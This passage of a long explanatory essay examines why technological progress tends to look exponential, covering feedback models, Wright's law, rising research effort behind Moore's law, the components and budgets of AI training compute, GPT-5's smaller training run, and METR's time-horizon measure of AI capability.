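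Moravec then assumed that computers produce the knowledge, so that $dW/dt = V$, and found that speed would become infinite at a finite date. He thought that $V = e^W$ was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But speed still became infinite when he weakened the link to $V = e^{\sqrt{W}}$, and even to $V = W^2$. He got an ordinary exponential only with $V = W$, which is Kurzweil's assumption.

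Kurzweil defends that assumption as conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. But if they multiply and computers also supply the new knowledge, the model predicts growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, rather than a faster exponential. Kurzweil knew this, and rejected infinite growth because matter and energy appear to be finite.

He preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and derived it by adding exponentially growing spending on computers to the model. This weakens the feedback account as an explanation, because he chose the form partly to fit his data and assumed the growth in spending.

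Kurzweil's fitted double exponential has also overestimated progress. It implied that $1,000 would buy $10^{16}$ calculations per second around 2023. Epoch AI's figures for the average AI chip imply that $1,000 bought about $7 \times 10^{13}$ 8-bit operations per second early that year, roughly a hundredth as many. Using cheaper consumer chips would narrow the gap, but probably not close it.

### Chips, systems and users

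A broader version of the argument covers feedback at three levels: chips, the computer systems that contain them, and the people who adopt those systems. Progress has to be exponential at every level, or the slowest level becomes a bottleneck.

Chips have an advantage over most products because they consist of huge numbers of identical parts, and twice as many parts can do twice as many calculations. So engineers can keep doubling performance by shrinking the same simple part. They have no comparable way to raise a car's fuel economy to 1,600 miles per gallon.

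Faster chips help only if the rest of the computer and its software can use them. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, even 1,000 processors make it less than ten times faster. Amdahl's law describes this limit for a task of fixed size, but people with more processors often take on bigger tasks. If the part that can run in parallel grows with the number of processors, 1,000 of them do about 900 times as much work as one in the same time.

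Revenue from growing use pays for the next round of improvement. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, so sales have to grow about 19% a year to keep that cost at a constant share of revenue. Adoption can supply that growth for a while because each user shows the technology to others, but it slows as fewer people are left to adopt it, which produces an S-curve. Companies respond by switching to a new technology when the old one nears its limit. For example, chip makers put several processors on one chip after heat stopped them from raising clock speeds.

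These jumps can keep growth going, but the growth rate depends on how often they come. Suppose each technology improves performance 1,000-fold before it runs out. If a new one takes over every 20 years, performance grows 41% a year on average. If the next one takes 30 years, growth falls to 26%. Companies have good reason to look for a replacement, but they can't be sure of finding one in time.

### Wright's law and Sahal's exponential

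Feedback can also work through production. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aircraft fell as a power of the number already built:

$$C = C_0 P^{-w}$$

Here $P$ is cumulative production, the total made so far, and $w$ measures how quickly cost falls as $P$ grows. Each doubling of $P$ multiplies cost by $2^{-w}$. A typical value of $w$ is 0.32, so cost falls 20% with each doubling. This pattern is now called Wright's law.

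Basnet and Magee point out that Wright studied only specific aircraft designs, which became cheaper to make as workers gained experience and got better tools. Later researchers applied his formula to whole technologies, whose designs also change. People who use the formula don't all agree that practice causes the pattern it describes.

Wright's law doesn't mention time. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed how it can nevertheless produce an exponential trend. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that $P = P_0 e^{rt}$, then

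$$C = C_0 P_0^{-w} e^{-wrt}$$

and cost falls at the constant rate $wr$. Suppose that cumulative production grows 30% a year, which makes $r$ equal to $\ln 1.3$, or 0.262. It doubles every 2.6 years, and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Multiplying 0.262 by 0.322 gives 0.084, so cost falls about 8% a year and halves in a little over eight years.

The exponential trend comes entirely from growth in production. If a factory made the same number of units every year, progress would slow down even though workers kept learning in the same way. Cumulative production would double between years 1 and 2, then by year 4, then by year 8. The first 20% fall in cost would therefore take one year, but the fall after year 8 would take eight years.

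Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the quantities in Sahal's formula for 51 products. The percentages below come from their estimates:

| Product | Growth in cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per doubling | Yearly fall in cost from Sahal's formula | Measured yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
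| DRAM | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Beer | 16% | 15% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The formula works well, but this doesn't show that experience lowers cost. Whenever production grows and cost falls at steady rates, dividing one rate by the other gives a value of $w$ that fits, whatever caused the fall. If experience is the cause, the table suggests that transistors got cheap so fast partly because production grew so fast. If cumulative production of transistors had grown only as fast as that of beer, the cost of transistors would have fallen about 12% a year instead of 39%.

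Wally Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, thinks Moore's law is a form of Wright's law. *Moore's Law is Unconstitutional!* (Rhines, 2019) argues that the two laws give the same trend if most savings come from smaller features and larger wafers, and if the cumulative number of transistors grows exponentially. On his account, Moore's law's doubling time lengthened from one year to two because growth in the number of transistors had slowed.

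That is an advantage over a plain exponential, which doesn't explain why the rate would change. But Moore thought progress slowed because designers had nearly exhausted the gains from clever circuit design. If he was right, slower technical progress may have held back sales, and not the reverse.

Rhines also claims that the learning curve will remain valid forever in a free market, which is too strong. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls. The plants' average efficiency rose from under 3% to over 30% in about 80 years, then hardly changed for half a century. Companies kept gaining experience with coal plants during those decades, but costs didn't fall as Wright's law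 would predict.

### Where the growth in production comes from

Sahal's derivation explains the exponential fall in costs by assuming that production grows exponentially. The obvious reason for production to grow is that falling prices attract buyers, and manufacturers gain experience by meeting that demand, which lowers prices further. According to Rhines, Texas Instruments in the 1960s priced new components based on their expected future cost to win a chosen share of the market.

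This loop also needs an exact balance if it is to produce an exponential by itself. Suppose that prices follow costs and that customers buy $\varepsilon$% more for each 1% fall in price. Annual production is then proportional to $C^{-\varepsilon}$, and annual production is also the rate at which cumulative production grows. With Wright's law, this gives

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = kP^{w\varepsilon}$$

which is the fragile equation again, with $p = w\varepsilon$. For a product with a 20% fall per doubling, growth is exponential only if customers buy 3.1% more for each 1% fall in price. If they respond less strongly, growth slows, and if they respond more strongly, it explodes.

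The balance matters much less if demand also grows for some outside reason, such as rising incomes or new uses. Suppose customers buy 2.5% more for each 1% fall in price, and demand at any given price grows 5% a year. The feedback is too weak to sustain exponential growth on its own, but it amplifies the outside growth about fivefold. Production eventually grows about 28% a year, and cost falls nearly 8% a year. If customers responded more or less strongly to price, these rates would change, but both trends would remain exponential as long as the feedback stayed below proportional.

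This makes feedback more believable as an amplifier than as the sole cause of a steady trend. The growth from outside the feedback loop still needs an explanation. The estimates from Lafond and colleagues imply that customers bought about 80% more transistors each year at 39% lower prices, so total spending grew about 9% a year.

### Why designs keep improving

Wright's law also does not explain why costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derived such a pattern from random trial and error. Their model treats a technology as a set of components, which can be parts of a product or steps in making it. For example, one step might be moving a box across a room, and a factory might replace the forklift that does this with a conveyor belt. Changing one component affects the cost of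 $d$ components, including itself.

At each attempt, the model picks a component at random and draws new random costs for everything it affects. It keeps the change only if their total cost goes down. In the simplest case, with one component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of beating the current cost $c$ is also $c$. On average, each success halves the cost and therefore the chance that the next attempt will succeed. As a result, cost falls roughly as one over the number of attempts.

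When components interact, an attempt has to improve several costs together, so success becomes rare faster. After $m$ attempts, cost eventually follows

$$c \propto m^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find very cheap versions of a single component. If $\gamma d = 3$, each doubling of the number of attempts cuts cost by about 21%, which is close to the typical figure for Wright's law.

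The model may also explain why some technologies improve more smoothly than others. Costs fall more smoothly when several components are equally hard to improve, because their separate advances average out. If one hard-to-improve component accounts for most of the cost, the total barely changes for a long time, until a rare success lowers it sharply.

The model explains why cost falls as a power law in the number of attempts, but not why it falls exponentially over time. With $\gamma d = 3$, each halving of the cost requires eight times as many total attempts. If engineers make the same number of attempts each year, a halving that took seven years will be followed by one that takes 56. The model produces Wright's law only if attempts rise in proportion to production, and an exponential trend only if attempts grow exponentially.

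Basnet and Magee's model produces that growth by combining existing ideas into new ones. One simulation started with ten ideas. At each step, the number of attempted combinations was half the number of existing ideas, and each attempt had a 25% chance of producing a new idea, so the pool grew 12.5% per step.

In this version, however, endlessly reusing the same idea counts as progress. When they allowed each basic idea to appear only once in any combination, ten basic ideas could produce at most 1,023 ideas, and growth flattened into an S-curve. To sustain growth, they added a second process in which science supplies new basic ideas and technology supplies better instruments for science. Growth was smooth when the simulation began with 20 basic ideas, but when it began with five and new ones arrived slowly, growth repeatedly stalled and its average rate fell by two-thirds.

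They then used the result from McNerney and colleagues to turn ideas into performance. If the pool of ideas grows at rate $K$, interactions reduce the growth in *usable* ideas to $K/d$. The scaling law described earlier then gives

$$\text{growth rate of performance} = \frac{AK}{d}$$

For chips, computing power per unit of volume rises roughly with the cube of any reduction in feature size, so $A$ is about 3, compared with 1 or less for combustion engines.

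Basnet and Magee acknowledge that the exponential depends on the assumption that inventors' effort rises. Every idea takes part in one attempted combination per step, so inventors have to make more attempts as the pool grows. If they made only five attempts at every step, as they do in the first, the initial ten ideas would grow to about 135 after 100 steps, compared with about 1.3 million with rising effort and unlimited reuse. Basnet and Magee support their assumption by citing the roughly exponential growth in patents, research spending and engineering graduates. This is reasonable evidence that effort has risen, but the need for rising effort means that more ideas alone do not create the exponential.

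### Testing experience against time

If experience drives progress, cumulative production should predict future costs better than elapsed time does. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this with cost and production data for 62 technologies. The study compared six formulas, including Wright's law, Moore's law (defined as an exponential fall in cost over time), and others that used annual production or combined several variables. It made forecasts from past dates using only the data available then, and compared them with actual later costs.

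Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was "not far behind", according to the abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). A small advantage across so many technologies is some evidence that experience matters, but weak evidence that it causes the trend.

Lafond and colleagues examined why the two laws perform so similarly. They used 51 of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's earlier study and estimated each trend from only five yearly changes. Their forecasts from Wright's law had an advantage because they used actual later production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even so, these forecasts were only slightly better. When the forecast from one law was too high, the forecast from the other was usually too high by a similar amount.

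Cumulative production is much smoother than annual production. If a product's annual output has grown 30% a year for a long time, its cumulative production has also grown 30% a year. If output then falls 35% in one year, cumulative production still grows 15%, because the new units add to a large existing total. The growth rate of annual output drops by 65 percentage points, while the growth rate of cumulative production, which measures experience, drops by only 15.

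If experience grew at a perfectly constant rate, the two laws would make identical forecasts. In both cases, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost would be

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the yearly shocks, $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ is the number of yearly changes behind the estimate. The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ comes from uncertainty about the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead from five yearly changes, trend uncertainty accounts for two-thirds of the total. With shocks of 15% a year, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 2.3. Such errors easily hide a small difference between the laws.

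When production grows steadily, forecasters can't separate the effect of experience from other causes of falling costs. Suppose experience grows at a constant rate $r$ and lowers cost at a rate $wr$, while causes unrelated to production lower it at a rate $b$. Cost then falls at a total rate of $b + wr$, and any split with the same sum fits the data equally well. If production grew irregularly, forecasters could check whether costs fall faster when experience grows faster.

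The split matters to a government that wants to make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. In the earlier example, cost fell 8% a year while cumulative production grew 30%. If experience caused the whole fall, raising production growth to 60% would make cost fall 14% a year. If experience had no effect, cost would keep falling 8% a year despite the extra purchases.

Some evidence counts against production experience as the main cause of progress. Lafond and colleagues cite research that found that technologies improved greatly before companies produced them in large quantities, and that costs fell exponentially in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. Basnet and Magee cite a study of 28 technologies that found no link between the number of patents in a field and its rate of improvement. Patents measure inventive work, not production, so this study doesn't directly test Wright's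 law, but it suggests that technologies benefit from ideas developed elsewhere.

### The Second World War as a natural experiment

In peacetime, it is hard to tell whether high production lowers costs or low costs raise production. World War II made it possible to separate the two effects, because the US government bought weapons to win the war, not because they had become cheap. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used an unusually large dataset on American military production to measure the effect of experience on costs.

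Wartime production also rose and then fell, according to the study's summary from INET Oxford, a research institute at the University of Oxford. This made the effects of experience and time easier to tell apart. For example, a factory might make 100 units in its first year, then 200, 400, 200 and 100. Its cumulative production triples in the second year but grows only 11% in the last. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, cost falls 30% in the second year and 3% in the last. If only time matters, cost falls by the same percentage every year.

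The study found that experience and a time trend unrelated to production each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. This is the best evidence here that increasing production can itself make a product cheaper, because the demand did not depend on the price. It is also evidence that Wright's law does not explain all of a peacetime trend, since costs would have kept falling without the extra experience, though more slowly.

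The half-and-half split may not apply to computer chips. Wartime factories were expanding under great pressure, and munitions plants that were short of capacity also improved their methods, outsourced work and tackled absenteeism. If these changes happened as production rose, they would look like the effects of experience, even if urgency mattered more than practice. The time trend includes every other cause of falling costs, from better machine tools to research in other industries, and the experiment doesn't show which of them sustained it.

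## Rising effort: more researchers and more money each year

Several models of learning and feedback produce a steady exponential only if effort also grows exponentially. In Basnet and Magee's model, inventors have to try more combinations as their stock of ideas grows. In the model from McNerney and colleagues, each halving of cost takes several times as many attempts as the last. Perhaps growing effort explains most of the exponential trend. Each step would then be harder than the last, and progress would continue at a constant percentage rate because companies pay for more research every year.

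Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

### Measuring the effort behind Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues calculated an "effective number of researchers" by dividing the total research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers. If spending rises tenfold while wages double, for example, this number rises fivefold. Dividing by wages also allows for some differences in ability, since a less able researcher should be paid less.

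They then used a simple equation for growth:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S$$

Here $A$ is the number of transistors on a chip, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, $S$ is the effective number of researchers and $\alpha$ is research productivity. Between 1971 and 2014 the growth rate stayed at about 35% a year in continuous terms, which is a doubling every two years. Since $S$ rose 18-fold, $\alpha$ must have fallen by the same factor. Research effort had to grow about 7% a year to keep the growth rate constant.

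Suppose productivity falls because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A common way to write this is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha_0 A^{-\beta} S$$

where $\beta$ measures how fast the work gets harder. If effort grows at a steady rate $n$, growth in $A$ settles at $n/\beta$. When chips improve faster than that, difficulty rises faster than effort and progress slows. When they improve more slowly, effort outpaces difficulty and progress speeds up. With the figures from Bloom and colleagues, $n$ is about 0.067 and $\beta$ about 0.19, so each doubling of the transistor count took about 14% more research than the one before.

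Steadily growing effort produces an exponential for any positive $\beta$, whereas pure feedback produces one only if its exponent is almost exactly 1. But the model can't explain why transistor counts grew 41% a year, because the value of $\beta$ comes from that observed growth.

### How solid is the factor of 18?

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object that the fall in productivity depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them raises the transistor count by a constant percentage each year. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same data would show researchers becoming about 64,000 times more productive, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

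In a reply published with the critique, Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They say they are really asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is also the question here, so the objection only slightly weakens the case for rising effort.

Guzey and colleagues make a stronger case when they question the size of the increase. Only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s were in semiconductors, so much of its research budget had little to do with packing transistors more densely. Bloom and colleagues adjust for this in a narrower estimate and find an eightfold rise. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining work now goes into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a fourfold rise. If the best people had also moved to software, and the average researcher now had a quarter as many ideas,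 there would be no rise.

They offer this to illustrate how fragile the number is, and they think it extremely unlikely that the required effort stayed constant. The wage adjustment should already capture part of any loss of talent, though they argue that pay varies less than ability.

The size of the increase affects what would have happened if effort had never grown. With $S$ constant, the model gives

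$$\frac{A(t)}{A(0)} = (1+\beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}$$

where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. Transistor counts doubling every two years rose about 3-million-fold over these 43 years, compared with the following increases at constant effort:

| Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Extra effort for each doubling | Rise in transistor count at constant effort |
|---|---|---|
| 18-fold | 14% | 1,100-fold |
| 8-fold | 10% | 3,200-fold |
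| 4-fold | 7% | 11,500-fold |

So even a fourfold rise in effort would have changed the transistor count by a factor of about 250. The calculation makes the convenient but unproven assumption that the work gets harder only because chips have already improved. If companies instead became worse at research as they grew, a constant number of researchers in well-run companies might have done better than the calculation implies.

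### Rock's law

Factories also became more expensive. Their cost doubled about every four years, a trend known as Rock's law after the investor Arthur Rock, and by 2015 a new factory cost about $14 billion. If transistor density doubles every two years and factories keep processing the same number of wafers, a factory built four years later costs twice as much but makes four times as many transistors, so the factory cost per transistor still halves.

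Total spending is harder to sustain. Estimates from Lafond and colleagues imply that spending on transistors grew about 9% a year, while under Rock's law the cost of a factory grows 19% a year. At those rates, the cost of one factory as a share of the industry's sales doubles about every eight years, so fewer companies can afford one. Rock's law may overstate the increase, because factory costs appear to have levelled off for a time in the late 1990s.

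### What makes up the growth in training compute

For AI the link between effort and result is more direct, since a developer can buy training compute. The amount used in one run is

$$C = B \times q \times T \times u$$

where $B$ is the cost of the hardware, $q$ is its peak number of operations per second per dollar, $T$ is the length of the run and $u$ is utilisation, the share of peak performance that the hardware actually achieves.

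Different datasets give estimates for each factor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, as quoted by Human Progress, found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.25-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also finds that utilisation has risen about 1.1-fold a year, though only 22 models have usable utilisation estimates.

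| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | 2× | 51% |
| Peak performance per dollar | 1.25× | 17% |
| Length of run | 1.4× | 25% |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 7% |
| All four together | 3.9× | 100% |

The product is close to the measured growth of four- or fivefold a year, even though the samples and periods differ. Spending accounts for more of that growth than the first row shows, because a longer run uses the hardware for longer and so costs more. Hardware cost and run length together make up the three-quarters of growth that comes from spending.

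Epoch AI has also split the growth by counting chips instead of dollars. For the ten largest models, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for better chips. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so each chip was only about 20% more powerful on average.

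One of these sources of growth, longer training runs, will soon run out. A company that delays a run can use better chips and methods, so Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, the 3.9-fold growth in the table would fall to about 2.8-fold, unless developers raised hardware spending about 2.8-fold a year instead of doubling it.

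### What a training run costs

A single training run still costs little compared with what the largest companies spend on computing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million and uses a figure of about $200 million for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and would spend about $9 billion in 2025. These two totals are based on press reports and a guess about how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over several years, so they could easily be off by a billion dollars.

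On these figures, GPT-4.5's final run used about 4% of a year's research computing. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. A developer can therefore increase its largest run much faster than its total budget for several years by giving that run a larger share. This can't last, because a run that starts at 4% of the budget can grow at most 25-fold this way.

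Capital spending at the big cloud companies has also grown more slowly than the cost of the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which is somewhat over 60% a year. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. If the cost of the largest run kept growing about 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would pass $725 billion in 2031.

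### When budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* works out what would happen if spending levelled off. Suppose that the compute behind the largest runs grows 3.55-fold a year and that better hardware supplies 1.4-fold. Budgets must then supply the rest:

$$\frac{3.55}{1.4} \approx 2.5$$

Growth of 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028 multiplies training compute by about 2,000. If budgets then stop growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance. Its doubling time rises from less than seven months to about two years, so the next factor of 2,000 takes between 22 and 23 years. Nesov therefore expects that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

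Budgets will probably keep growing. If they grew 10% a year, the second factor of 2,000 in compute would arrive around 2045. An estimate based on chip counts gives nearly the same growth rate. Recent annual growth might consist of 1.35-fold from more efficient chips, 1.65-fold from higher production of AI chips and 1.5-fold from using a larger share of them in one training run. The last source must eventually run out, because the share can't exceed 100%. If production then grew 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year, compared with 1.54-fold if budgets grew 10% and hardware improved 1.4-fold.

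Hardware progress might also slow once budget growth slows, which would make 1.4-fold a year too optimistic. Nvidia pays for its research out of chip sales, and if sales stopped growing, its research budget might too. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest that progress would then slow gradually. If sustaining price-performance growth takes 7% more research each year, as it did for transistor counts, ten years of flat research would lower that growth from 1.4-fold to about 1.2-fold a year.

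Turning money into chips and buildings also takes time. Epoch AI cites Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power and has a lead time of four to five years. A significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. To quadruple compute every year with a two-year lead time, a company has to order 16 times what it has now. With a four-year lead time, it has to order 256 times what it has now, and commit the money long before it knows how well the models it releases in the meantime will sell.

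*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts that the slowdown will come a little later. Training compute would keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031, by which time each leading company would be spending at least $100 billion a year on computing, half of it for training. After that, training compute would grow little faster than price-performance improves.

### Why budgets might grow exponentially

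Companies often pay for research and equipment out of revenue, which can grow by a percentage each year. If a company always reinvests the same share, its budget grows as fast as its revenue. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. This more than threefold growth is close to the growth in training costs. Axios put the figure near $70 billion in September 2026, but that number is uncertain because it came from unnamed sources.

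If the Axios figure is roughly right, spending $100 billion a year on computing no longer looks far beyond OpenAI's means, and budgets may level off later than Nesov expected. But if reinvested revenue explains the growth in budgets, the growth in revenue still needs explaining. Revenue had also only recently become large enough to pay for much of the spending, so reinvestment can't explain how budgets grew in the years before AI models earned much.

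Investors' expectations explain those years better. A developer can spend several times what it earns if investors believe the next model will sell. This can raise a budget very quickly, but the money can also disappear quickly if investors change their minds. The telecommunications companies Global Crossing and Level 3 had the largest building plans of the dot-com boom, worth roughly $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 prices, and spending collapsed soon afterwards.

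Competition gives companies a reason to keep improving their models. Epoch AI found that models that run on an ordinary personal computer match frontier capabilities in less than a year, so a company that stayed at today's level would soon have little left to sell. Competitors might also grow at similar rates because each tries to match the others. Epoch AI estimated that the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each grew about fivefold a year up to May 2024, and Meta's grew about sevenfold. The margins of error are wide (threefold to tenfold for OpenAI), and all three companies faced similar hardware prices, so this is only weak evidence that they were copying one another.

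Spending also started low enough to multiply many times before reaching a limit. The first large language models cost a negligible share of world output, and even the $725 billion planned for 2026 is under 1% of it. Together, these reasons make fast growth in budgets unsurprising for a decade or so, but none of them explains why budgets should grow 3.5-fold a year instead of twofold, or why that rate should stay constant.

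### GPT-5, a smaller run on a larger budget

Each full GPT generation used about 100 times as much compute as the last until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations to continue the trend. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out months earlier.

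Epoch's explanation is that post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, had become a better use of money than pre-training on huge amounts of text. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason made post-training much more productive. Epoch estimates that these methods could reduce the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of ten. Developers could then spend about $22 million to match a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

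OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more post-training data, and OpenAI was short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. In Transformer, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster". Rivalry usually pushes companies to spend more, but here it led OpenAI to release a smaller model sooner.

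Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from using 1% as much compute as pre-training to using the same amount in eight months, and any further growth would require much more total compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but has not published its training compute, so outsiders cannot check the prediction.

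The case suggests that the compute of the final run is a poor measure of effort, since OpenAI's budget for research computing grew by about 80% in the year that its flagship run shrank. More widely, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest models kept to the trend of fivefold annual growth, which amounts to a more than 50-fold increase over that period, but they were often not the best.

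### Is time a better predictor than investment?

A commenter in an online discussion of AI forecasts found that transistor counts followed time more closely than investment, the opposite of what should happen if effort drives progress. The logarithm of the transistor count did not make a very straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the industry's yearly revenue and investment. The line was notably straighter against cumulative investment, and slightly straighter still against time. Allowing three years for investment to take effect made no important difference. The commenter used a plot produced by an AI model and stopped the fit at 2010, so this is only a rough check.

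Even if the result is right, it is roughly what the effort model predicts. Research adds to what engineers already know, so a chip reflects decades of effort. Suppose the industry cuts research by 20% for one year and then returns to its old plan. In the model, the transistor count ends that year only about 7% below its path, a tenth of a doubling, which is too little to see on a logarithmic chart, while the dip in investment is clear. Chip sales rise and fall with the business cycle, and plotting a smooth quantity against one that fluctuates gives an uneven line whether or not the second causes the first.

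Cumulative investment smooths out yearly fluctuations, and it did fit better. Time kept only a small advantage, much like the near tie between Wright's law and Moore's law, where experience and time had both increased too steadily to separate their effects. But if a brief change in effort barely shows, testing this account requires a lasting one.

Some of the commenter's result is still unexplained, because progress per doubling of cumulative investment seemed to rise over time, while the model predicts that it should stay constant or fall. Faster computers may have made chip designers more productive, or some steps may take a certain number of years however much money a company has. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, for instance, did not reach mass production until the late 2010s, although its optics were demonstrated in a laboratory in 1986.

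### Does effort cause the trend or follow it?

Rising effort could also result from the trend. A chip company whose sales are growing tends to hire more researchers, whether or not it needs them. If the extra researchers achieved nothing, Bloom and colleagues would still measure a fall in productivity, because spending rose while growth stayed the same.

A comparison of the rival chip companies Intel and AMD seems to support this suspicion. In the data published with the study, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's rose 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's processors became about six times faster on a common test and Intel's only 1.5 times. AMD had started well behind and may have learned from Intel's work. It had also stopped making its own chips and came to rely on TSMC. Research spending by TSMC and the equipment suppliers rose about eightfold between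 1995 and 2015, after adjusting for wages. AMD could spend less partly because other companies paid for much of its progress.

One could also accept that researchers matter but object that the target determines the effort, because companies aim for a new generation of chips every two years and hire whoever they need to deliver it. This is probably at least partly true, and it fits the control system described earlier, in which companies keep adding effort as the work gets harder. But companies still need that added effort to sustain constant growth, and one that kept the target but froze its research budget would fall behind. The effort account can therefore explain how the growth rate stayed constant for decades, while targets, competition and profit determine what that rate is.

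The direction of causation is clearer for training compute, because more money buys more chips. But budgets also respond to results. OpenAI and its rivals raised their spending after finding that larger models worked better, and OpenAI moved money away from larger pre-training runs once another method offered more improvement per dollar.

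## Why measures of AI capability also look exponential

Developers multiply training compute to get better models, and by METR's measure the models have improved exponentially too. This measure, the time horizon, is based on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes how METR measures the length of each task. Typically about four software engineers attempt it, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts the tasks several times without help, and a program marks the results.

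METR then fits a curve to the model's chance of success $p$ on tasks that take a person $t$ minutes:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

$a$ is higher for more capable models, and $b$ measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When $p$ is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{a/b}$. With $a = 6$ and $b = 1$, the time horizon is 64 minutes, and the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes. The formula does not include how long the model itself takes. It also does not include the model's release date, so exponential growth in time horizons is not built into the method.

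### How fast time horizons have grown

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time for 2019–2025 at about seven months, which is roughly 3.3-fold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives shorter doubling times for recent years:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
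|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The first row didn't change, partly because METR had no new measurements for models before 2023 and reused the old ones.

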